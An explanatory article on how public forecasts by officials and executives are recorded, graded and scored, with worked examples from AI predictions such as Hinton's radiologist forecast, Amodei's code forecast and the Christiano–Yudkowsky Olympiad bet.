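# Accountability for confident public forecasts by officials and executives

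## What does it mean to hold a public forecaster to account?

Accountability for public forecasts means comparing what officials, executives and commentators said would happen with what did happen, and attaching some consequence to the result. People vote, invest and choose careers based on forecasts such as a finance minister's prediction of growth or a technology executive's prediction of what machines will do in five years, yet hardly anybody counts how often a given speaker was right. Since the 1980s, a scattered group of psychologists, economists, writers and government agencies has tried to change that, using tools that range from public lists of predictions to betting markets. Courts and legislatures have older tools. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes all these tools harder to use, because the technology changes faster than most of them work and because enthusiasts, sceptics and people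 who fear disaster all make confident forecasts about it.

### Forecasts and statements that resemble them

A forecast is a statement about a future event that can turn out true or false. "By the end of 2028, AI will write most new code at large American companies" is a forecast, though someone still has to decide how to measure it. A promise, such as "we will publish our safety tests before we release the model," commits the speaker to an act. Breaking that promise is not a forecasting error. "We aim to halve our energy use by 2030" states a goal, and people can sensibly adopt goals they expect to miss. A sales pitch, such as "this assistant will transform your office," is usually too vague to turn out false.

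Warnings are hard to score because they can be self-defeating, meaning that they prompt the action that stops them from coming true. Someone who says "unless hospitals repair this software, attackers will shut one down" hopes to be wrong. If the hospitals make the repairs and no attack succeeds, the warning may still have been sound, but a naive scorekeeper would mark it as an error. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2011), gives the "Y2K" computer bug as a still-disputed example: little broke at the turn of 2000, either because the danger was small or because people acted on the alarm.

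Public figures blur these categories partly because one sentence can fit several of them. "Our cars will drive themselves next year" can be a forecast, a promise, a goal and a pitch at once, and when the year is over the speaker can choose whichever reading holds up best. Public figures also have motives other than accuracy. In the interview *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock (2012) recalled that critics had called his early research politically naive. They said pundits make their living by entertaining an audience and flattering its prejudices, and need only avoid being caught in an obvious mistake.

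Tetlock came to accept much of this. In a 2015 master class published by the online magazine Edge, he used the term "functionalist blurring" for statements that mix a wish to be accurate with self-promotion, defence of past positions and loyalty to a political camp. Listeners cannot tell how much each motive contributes, and he doubts that the speakers can either. His extreme example is Dick Morris, a Republican pollster who predicted a surge for Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election. By Tetlock's account, Morris later explained that he had known the campaign was failing and wanted to cheer up his own side. For less extreme cases, Tetlock suggests a rough self-test in which forecasters enter a contest that rewards only accuracy and see how much their probabilities change. The size of the change is some indication of how far other goals had influenced their earlier forecasts. The motive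 makes little difference to the audience, because viewers who believed Morris got bad information either way.

### Calibration, base rates and resolution criteria

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the predicted events happen. If about 70% of the events a person called 70% likely happened, the person is well calibrated at that level. The political analysts in Tetlock's early research were poorly calibrated. When they claimed to be 80 or 90% sure, they were often right only 60 or 70% of the time.

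Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single result is weak evidence of it. Tetlock's example is Nate Silver, the statistician who favoured Barack Obama to win in 2012. If Silver had put Obama's chances at 80% and Romney had won, Tetlock thinks Silver's reputation would have collapsed, although an 80% forecast allows for the other result one time in five. Such a miss should have lowered people's trust in Silver somewhat. By the same reasoning, Obama's actual win did not prove that Silver was an exceptional forecaster.

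A person can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new, which is why base rates matter. The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Tetlock and Mellers observe that anyone can forecast summer rain in Phoenix, Arizona, very successfully by saying "no rain" every day. Forecasters show skill only by doing better than that kind of rule. For some events, though, nobody can say what the right comparison is. Tetlock and Mellers ask, for example, what the base rate was in 1991 for the break-up of a multi-ethnic empire like the Soviet Union. Forecasts about a new technology often have the same problem.

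Resolution criteria are the written rule for deciding whether a forecast came true, including a deadline and a source of evidence. Tetlock describes a check called the Clairvoyance Test, which a question fails if someone who could see the future would still need to ask what a word like "unrest" or "could" meant. "The eurozone is doomed" fails this test, while "Greece will formally withdraw from the eurozone by May 2013" passes but is a much narrower claim.

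### Four requirements

Tetlock and Mellers describe accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. For public forecasts, this means four requirements.

1. A record of what the speaker said, with the date and the exact words, kept for failures as well as successes.
2. A rule for judging it, preferably one that both sides accepted before the outcome was known.
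3. A judge who applies the rule and has no stake in the verdict.
4. A consequence, which can be as mild as a change in how seriously people take the speaker next time.

A bet with clear terms can be settled without resolving the disagreement behind it. *This is how to settle public debates* (Tetlock, 2016) describes a bet between two economists. In early 2014, Tyler Cowen bet Bryan Caplan that US unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next twenty years. Two years later it stood at 4.9%. Cowen conceded at once, but pointed out that the share of the population in work had barely moved and said he felt he had won. Nobody disputed the result, but it changed no one's view of the economy, because the bet covered only the unemployment rate and the argument was about much more. Tetlock proposes using a larger set of questions and a neutral arbiter, perhaps a think tank.

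The main tools each supply some of the four requirements.

| Tool | Record | Rule | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast registry (a public, dated list of predictions) | Yes; this is its purpose | Only if entries carry resolution criteria | Sometimes: editors or volunteers | Reputation, if anyone looks |
| Numerical score | No; it needs one to work on | Yes, a formula | No; someone must first settle the outcome | None by itself |
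| Prediction market (bets that pay out if an event happens) | Of prices, not of the speaker's words | Yes, in the contract | Yes, usually the operator | Money, but for traders; the speaker risks nothing |
| Testimony to a legislature | Yes, a transcript | None for forecasts | Legislators, if they return to the matter | Penalties for lying, not for being wrong |
| Legal liability | Yes, in company filings and statements | Yes, but mostly about honesty and disclosure | Yes, a court | Damages or penalties |
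| Official review of forecasts | Yes | Usually a comparison with outcomes | Yes, though often the forecasting body itself | Mostly an obligation to explain |

No tool in the table is complete by itself. Those that measure accuracy tend to have weak consequences, while the law, which has the harshest, mainly tests something other than accuracy. Combining tools could fill the gaps. For example, a registry could take its entries from testimony, and a scoring formula could rate them.

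Another weakness of tools that depend on consent is that prominent forecasters can refuse to take part. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner invited well-known pundits into a forecasting tournament, a contest in which many people give probabilities on the same questions. More than 90% declined, according to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, and the few who were willing wanted total anonymity. Some of those who declined said they were not in the prediction business. Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen, writing for the political-science site Good Authority, argue that established columnists refuse because they are already at the top, so a public score can only embarrass them. The same reasoning applies to ministers and chief executives, probably more strongly.

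### Outcomes, process and luck

Outcome accountability means judging people by whether their forecasts came true. Process accountability means judging them by how they reached their forecasts, including whether they checked their sources, stated their uncertainty and considered other explanations. The choice matters partly because luck affects results, so good methods don't always produce accurate forecasts.

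Suppose one forecaster picks the right side of yes-or-no questions 70% of the time and another flips a coin. On any single question, there is a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that the coin-flipper is right and the skilled forecaster is wrong. Over fifty independent questions, the coin-flipper has only a 1–2% chance of finishing ahead. Winter-Levy and Trefethen propose that pundits make one testable prediction a week, which would give a columnist about fifty in a year. An executive who makes two big forecasts about a technology in a decade will never come near fifty, so judging that executive on outcomes alone mostly rewards or punishes luck.

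Tetlock and Mellers describe the problem with a simple model from economics. The value of an analyst's work is *y* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is effort and *e* is luck, and pay is *w* = *s* + *by*, a fixed salary *s* plus a bonus at rate *b*. Pure process accountability sets *b* to zero. The larger the swings in *e*, the more a bonus rewards luck, and the more a cautious analyst will prefer the fixed salary. It is less clear what the employer should want, because it would like to reward only skill, but an unpredictable world also makes it tempting to push the blame for mistakes down to the analysts.

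Outcome and process accountability can both be abused. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose from the previous year, shifted the timing of shipments to produce smooth growth. Tetlock and Mellers expect forecasters under outcome accountability to manipulate their results in similar ways, such as by adding easy questions or reclassifying errors as "almost right". Process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts spend their effort on looking rigorous. It also gives dissenters less protection than outcome accountability does when their colleagues think their method is wrong but their forecasts turn out to be right.

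Pressure over outcomes can also change the kind of error people make without making them better at forecasting. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) imagine three equally skilled analysts looking for countries that secretly build nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on slight evidence, one waits for strong evidence, and the third falls in between. If they are punished for missing a threat, all three will raise more alarms, including more false ones. US intelligence agencies were blamed for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers call this cycle of blame "accountability ping-pong".

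Experiments do not support psychologists' long-standing preference for process accountability as a general rule. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgment than outcome accountability on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. Most public forecasting is both random and political, and *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks. Accountability sometimes made judgment worse, although certain types helped in some settings.

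Outsiders seldom see how a minister or an executive arrived at a forecast, so a long run of outcomes may be the only evidence they have. Political loyalties also affect which standard people prefer. According to a review chapter, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, partisans tend to want no-excuses outcome tests for people they distrust and gentler process tests for people they trust.

### Where the idea came from

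In 1983 and 1984, Tetlock served on a National Research Council committee on American–Soviet relations, at a time when liberals and conservatives were making opposite predictions about how Moscow would respond to American policy. Neither camp foresaw what Mikhail Gorbachev did after he came to power. Yet afterwards, Tetlock says, nearly everyone had a compelling explanation for it, and people drew whatever lessons they liked. This led him to start running small forecasting tournaments to see whether anyone could do better, and he published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts in that study never had to answer for their forecasts in public, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*).

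In his 2005 essay *Accountability for Everyday Prophets*, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin called for a public predictions registry, an idea he had already used in his novel *Earth*. Volunteers would log the forecasts of anyone who claimed special foresight, including those the forecaster would rather forget. A "specificity multiplier" would raise the value of forecasts that gave names, places and exact dates, so vague prophecies like those of Nostradamus would score close to zero. Brin expected the first targets to be psychics, but he also wanted the registry to inform leadership. He tells of a junior State Department officer who insisted that Saddam Hussein would invade Kuwait, fell out with his superiors over it and left, and did not get his job back after he was proved right. A registry might match people like him with the charismatic people who end up in power. Brin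 treated warnings as a separate category, which he called "self-preventing prophecies".

The scheme had a precursor in the 1970s, when people mailed predictions on postcards to a post office box in New York, until the organisers could no longer cope with sorting through shoeboxes of them. One weakness of Brin's version is that a precise forecast of something nearly certain would score well unless the registry also allowed for base rates. The essay also credits *Earth* with at least 14 successful predictions without counting the misses, a habit that a registry is meant to break. In *A registry for predictions*, a post on a disarmament policy blog, Merçay (2007) hoped more modestly that a registry would make analysts more rigorous and less overconfident.

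From 2011 a US intelligence research agency paid for much larger tournaments, and Tetlock began to argue that the method could be useful in public debate as well as in intelligence work. Tetlock and Scoblic (2015), in *The Power of Precise Predictions*, a *New York Times* article, used the nuclear deal with Iran as their example. Former vice president Dick Cheney had said the deal would lead to a nuclear-armed Iran, but gave no date. Tetlock and Scoblic proposed that both camps give probabilities on narrower questions, such as whether Iran would export or dilute its surplus enriched uranium by the day the deal took effect. They admitted that such questions do not fully answer what people want to know, which is whether the deal makes anyone safer. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open then ran a public challenge on the deal, and asked participants for their views of it so that it could compare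 the accuracy of the two camps and test whether forecasting moderated opinions. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) presented the proposal to a scientific readership in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, published in *Science*.

A later article in the same line of research, *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), narrows the claim. It argues that a scholar's forecasting record reveals little about whether the scholar's theory is true, and that it is unfair to fault theories of international relations for failing to produce clean predictions. But once theorists enter a high-stakes policy debate, it is reasonable to ask how their earlier forecasts turned out.

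## How is a public statement turned into a claim that can be graded?

People who make forecasts in speeches and interviews almost never supply resolution criteria, so a grader has to write them afterwards, sometimes years later and often already knowing what happened. The grader's choices in defining the claims and criteria can determine the verdict before anyone looks at the evidence. In December 2024 the *National Law Review* published 65 expert predictions about AI and the law for the coming year. The Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes a check of these predictions, which had to be split into 141 separate claims. The experts had given no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria, and many of the claims were so vague that they could hardly fail.

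### From quotation to question

Turning a statement into a gradable claim starts with a recording or transcript, because the words people remember often lack the part a grader needs. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a research nonprofit, gave a US Senate subcommittee a probability and a date: "about 50% chance by end of 2028." He had described the event a few sentences earlier. According to the published text, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), it was that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI succeed in training AI systems to do their whole research process.

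That is more precise than most public forecasts, but it includes no test for whether the event has happened. AI systems might run nearly all the experiments while people still choose the problems, and a grader has to decide beforehand whether that counts. A company statistic could serve as the test, such as the one Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But Anthropic would then decide what "leads" means in a test of a forecast about its own progress.

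Next, the grader splits the statement into single claims and sets aside promises, goals and sales pitches. The verb doesn't reliably distinguish these from forecasts. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects the code written by its model Claude to be better than its engineers' code "within the year", which is a forecast. It also expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is closer to a promise because it concerns Anthropic's own choices.

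Each remaining claim needs an event, a deadline and a source of evidence, and a grader can't always honestly supply what is missing. The columnist Bret Stephens wrote that Iran would probably get its bomb "sooner or later", in one of the claims about the Iran nuclear deal that Good Authority collected in 2015. A grader who added "by 2025" would be attributing to Stephens a forecast he didn't make. It would be better to mark the claim as ungradable and invite him to name a date. If a claim gives a range, such as "three to six months", the fair deadline is the later end.

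Even people who plan to grade their own forecasts can leave it unclear what would count as a failure. In January 2026, a writer at the AI blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, the writer decided the forecast had clearly failed, but then looked more closely and found the result more ambiguous.

Graders usually void a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, so it counts neither for nor against the forecaster. Kokotajlo told the senators that if the big companies automate their research, they will have swarms of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm of about a thousand that had attacked the company Hugging Face. That forecast would normally be void if the companies never automated their research.

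Claims about the effect of a decision are harder to grade. Nicholas Kristof wrote in 2015 that if Congress killed the Iran deal, the odds of an Iranian bomb would rise. Congress did not kill it, and even if it had, a single outcome could not have shown whether the odds had changed. Kristof could have given two probabilities of a bomb, one if Congress killed the deal and one if it didn't, and a grader could then have scored the one that applied.

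### Words that stand in for probabilities

In 1951 the CIA's estimates office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the office's leaders, what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

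Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed assigning numbers to words that express likelihood. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. He called colleagues who disliked the idea "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians".

Later studies found the same spread among ordinary readers. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) collected about 1,700 responses to an online survey, and most people's figures for a "real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked volunteers to interpret sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%. Readers typically gave much lower figures, even when they could consult the panel's definitions. In a larger study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that readers came closer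 to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

US intelligence agencies now have a common scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, sets these ranges for analysts who express likelihood in words:

| Terms | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
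| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

No chief executive has agreed to this table, so if one says a product is "likely" to arrive by June, a grader can apply the 55–80% range only as an openly stated assumption, and should check whether the assessment changes between 55% and 80%. The table gives no range for "may" or "could". Good Authority criticized another columnist, David Brooks, for writing only that the Iran deal "may" raise the chance of war, which commits him to almost nothing. Such statements should be recorded but not scored.

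### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years." *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's registry of predictions about AI, quotes the forecast second-hand without this hedge.

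The ledger graded Hinton's forecast on employment. Under its rule, the forecast came true if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, with falling demand or headcount, and failed if the workforce kept growing. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, amid a persistent shortage, so the ledger marked the forecast "Missed". These figures cover a longer period than the forecast's window of 2016 to 2021, but the mismatch probably doesn't change the result.

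The bigger difficulty is that Hinton's forecast was about whether software would outperform radiologists, which hiring figures don't measure. A hospital can hire more radiologists even where software reads certain scans more accurately, because the number of scans grows, the law requires a doctor's signature, or radiologists also do other work.

Grading Hinton's forecast by diagnostic accuracy gives a more mixed result, which depends on how broad the claim is. Scott McKinney and colleagues (2020) tested a deep-learning system on mammograms from Britain and the United States. It produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers than the original clinical readings, and it beat all six radiologists in a separate comparison. Hinton was right if the criterion is "better than radiologists on at least one important reading task by the end of 2021".

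Other evidence from the same years gives his forecast less support. Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues (2019) pooled 14 studies that had compared deep learning with health professionals on the same images, across several fields of medicine. The software and the professionals detected nearly the same share of disease, 87.0% and 86.4%. Karoline Freeman and colleagues (2021) reviewed breast-screening systems and found that 34 of the 36 in three large studies were less accurate than a single radiologist. So if "better than radiologists" means better across their ordinary work, the five-year forecast failed. The ten-year version is not due until late 2026, and a grader would need accuracy data from that year to settle it.

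The headcount test still has some merit. Hinton also gave advice that made sense only if people who started training in 2016 would struggle to find work, and they did not. A fair record would therefore grade the forecast about jobs (wrong) separately from the one about accuracy (right on some tasks, wrong across the field by 2021). The ledger's label, "Radiologists obsolete", merges the two.

### "90 percent of the code"

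Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, that in programming "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

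News accounts soon made this prediction sound more definite. Business Insider's version, which Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes, opened with AI writing all of the code within a year and mentioned the 90% figure later. The Information reported that Amodei predicted 90% "of all code". He said "the code", and the context supports two readings. "What we are finding" sounds like a report from inside Anthropic, but he was answering a question about jobs in the whole economy, and he went on to say that the same thing would happen in every industry.

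Amodei gave no probability for the code forecast. Earlier in the conversation he had said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners within two to four years, but a grader should not apply that number to a different forecast. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the middle of his range, 4.5 months, as his median and infers that he gave the code forecast about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. His words are also consistent with the range being an 80% interval with equal tails, which would make the figure 90%.

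If the forecast is read as covering "all code", it came due on September 10, 2025 and missed by a wide margin. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and a smaller share of those from elsewhere.

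The forecast also missed, though by less, if it is read as referring only to code at Anthropic. Redwood Research estimated in October 2025, partly from conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared code. On a minority of teams, the share was around 90%. Including scripts that people run once and throw away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than 50%.

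Amodei graded his own forecast more generously. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly".

The share inside Anthropic then rose quickly. In January 2026 a company spokesperson told Fortune that it was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic reported that by May Claude had written more than 80% of merged code, and the company's leaders put the figure at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code were included. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically. If Claude wrote 82% of the lines and such software wrote 10%, Claude's share of the other 90% would be 82/90, or 91%. So on a reasonable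 definition, the forecast had come true or very nearly true at Anthropic by the spring of 2026. In September Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI systems write almost all the code at such companies.

Elsewhere, AI's share of new code was rising but still lower. Google put its own share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) on GitHub in September 2026 began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March. JetBrains Research (2026), part of a programming-tools company, found that about 23% of developers still write most of their code by hand. Nobody has measured AI's share across the whole industry, but these figures make it hard to believe that it had reached 90%.

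### Right direction, wrong date

Graders should mark the dated claim as a miss and keep that grade when the event happens later. Amodei chose the date, and it was the surprising part of what he said. AI's share of new code was already climbing by March 2025, so listeners would have learned little from a forecast that it would climb further.

A grade of "missed" alone treats Amodei the same as someone who predicted something that never happened, so the record should also include the delay. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that the Anthropic version of the prediction would take 9 to 15 months from the original statement to come true. Anthropic's figures for May 2026, at 14 months, fit that guess. Amodei's outer limit was six months, so the real interval was perhaps twice as long or a little more. The record should also show that anyone who said AI would not write most of a leading company's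 code this decade was much further off. If a speaker's predictions keep taking two or three times as long as promised, listeners can correct for that in later forecasts, but only if the grader has recorded the interval instead of "basically right".

Some graders give such cases a "partial" verdict, and how they score partials can change the overall success rate a good deal. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if each partial earns half a point. Publishing all three counts lets readers decide how much credit a partial deserves.

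### When graders disagree

Several people graded the 90% forecast, and most judged it wrong, but for different reasons. The AI Forecast Ledger lists it as missed. Redwood Research tested the forecast against merged lines of code at Anthropic and called it probably false "in a straightforward sense". *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, grades it "False in the relevant sense" because the grader rejects the number of lines as a measure. At Daring Fireball, a technology blog, the author had marked the date expecting to laugh at the forecast, but decided a year later that Amodei was wrong mainly in being "too facile".

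Lines are the most natural reading of "90 percent of the code", and a grader who substitutes a better measure is again grading a different forecast from the one that was made. The objection to counting lines does have some merit. Redwood Research guessed that even at 90%, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Language models can now do much of this work. The best measurements of how well they do it come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes used AI agents to draft questions from news articles and company reports, refine the wording and discard weak questions. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of these and judged 12 to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

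Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then researched each outcome, and a fourth, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, stepped in when they disagreed. The three agreed on 1,368 questions, or 91%. A human expert resolved a random 100 questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors by the system. Two were wrong answers the opposite of the expert's, and two were yes-or-no answers to questions the expert would have voided because the named source had no data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

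Reluctance to void a question is a serious fault when grading public statements, because so many of them should be voided. On their own, the Gemini agents would have voided none of the 1,499 questions, and they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Their mistakes also overlapped. Two copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while a copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on about 100, which suggests that using more copies of one model adds less independence than it appears to.

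The error rate for remarks like Hinton's is probably higher, since Bosse and colleagues' system kept only questions that it rated as very certainly resolvable. The AI Forecast Ledger had two models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check its Hinton verdict blind, and both agreed. However, both used the headcount rule, and the ledger marks the quotation itself as "not model-verified".

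## How is accuracy scored, and how can scores be gamed?

Once a grader has decided whether a claim came true, a formula can combine the outcome with the probability the speaker gave. The most widely used formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who says 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Some sources add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

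The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. Giving the right answer 50% scores 1 bit, and giving it 25% scores 2 bits. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score near certainty. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, only slightly better than the 0.998 for saying 99.9%. The same two errors score 6.6 and 10 bits. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score, so their average stays infinite however accurate their later forecasts are. Public figures call things certain fairly often, so a registry that used this score would have to decide how to handle those forecasts.

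### Why exaggeration costs points

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The forecaster then expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The report affects only the squared term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 60% but says 90% for effect expects a score 0.09 worse than if they had said 60%. The expected logarithmic score is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), and setting its derivative with respect to *p* to zero also gives *p* = *q*.

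Some reasonable-looking formulas reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. If a registry averaged the absolute gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o* instead of the squared gap, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.30 for claiming 100%.

Proper rules can also rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, which one forecaster puts at 90% and another at 51%. The Brier score narrowly favours the 51% forecast, while the spherical score, another proper rule, favours the 90% forecast. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see any forecasts.

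The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their average score and can't influence the outcome. Executives violate the second assumption whenever they forecast their own company's products. For example, a chief executive who has promised a launch by June can meet the deadline by releasing an unfinished product.

For dates and quantities, statisticians use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold ("by March", "by April" and so on). If the speaker gives a single date with no uncertainty, the score is the gap between that date and the actual one. On the narrow reading of Amodei's code forecast, he predicted six months and it took about fourteen, so the score would be about eight months.

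### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score mixes several things together, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Group the forecasts by stated probability. In group *k* there are *n*ₖ forecasts with probability *p*ₖ, and a fraction *f*ₖ of the events happened. Across all *N* forecasts the fraction was *f*. Then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

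The first term measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second term, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Higher resolution lowers the score. The third term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

Suppose a minister makes 100 forecasts. She calls 50 events 80% likely, and 35 of them happen. She calls the other 50 events 20% likely, and 5 happen. Her forecasts for each group are ten percentage points too high, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. The events happened 70% of the time in the first group, 10% in the second and 40% overall. Each group's rate is 30 percentage points from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Her Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16. A reader couldn't tell from the Brier score alone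 that she was slightly miscalibrated but very good at telling the two kinds of event apart.

The uncertainty term is also the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate for every question. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On events after the models' training data ended, four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Repeating the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so about half of the models' advantage over always saying 50% required no knowledge of any individual question.

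### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, stated probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave his own probability as 8% and, after emailing Yudkowsky, treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. They were betting for credibility, which Christiano measured in bits.

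The event happened in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's system earned 35 of 42 points within the contest's time limit and that the Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers. According to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed the result.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score, gold (what happened) | Brier score, no gold | Bits, gold (what happened) | Bits, no gold |
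|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 | 3.64 | 0.12 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| Someone who said 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both men scored much worse than someone who had said 50%. Yudkowsky beat Christiano by exactly one bit because he gave the event twice the probability. If no AI had won, Christiano would have beaten Yudkowsky by only about an eighth of a bit, because the probabilities they gave that outcome, 92% and 84%, were close.

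The AI Forecast Ledger lists the gold medal as a "Hit" under Yudkowsky's name, and its entry gives no probabilities. A reader would conclude that he had predicted it. On the agreed figure, he thought it about five times likelier not to happen. It is also the only hit among the ledger's five settled forecasts as of August 2026, so the headline success rate of 20% rests entirely on someone who expected the opposite. A plain "Miss" for Christiano would be just as misleading, because it would put him with people who called the idea impossible. (Superforecasters had thought it unlikely too.)

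Yudkowsky may have thought the probability was well above 16%, and Christiano urged him to publish a higher number in advance so that he could claim more credit. He didn't, so a fair scorer has to use 16%. If he had published 30%, his Brier score would have been 0.49.

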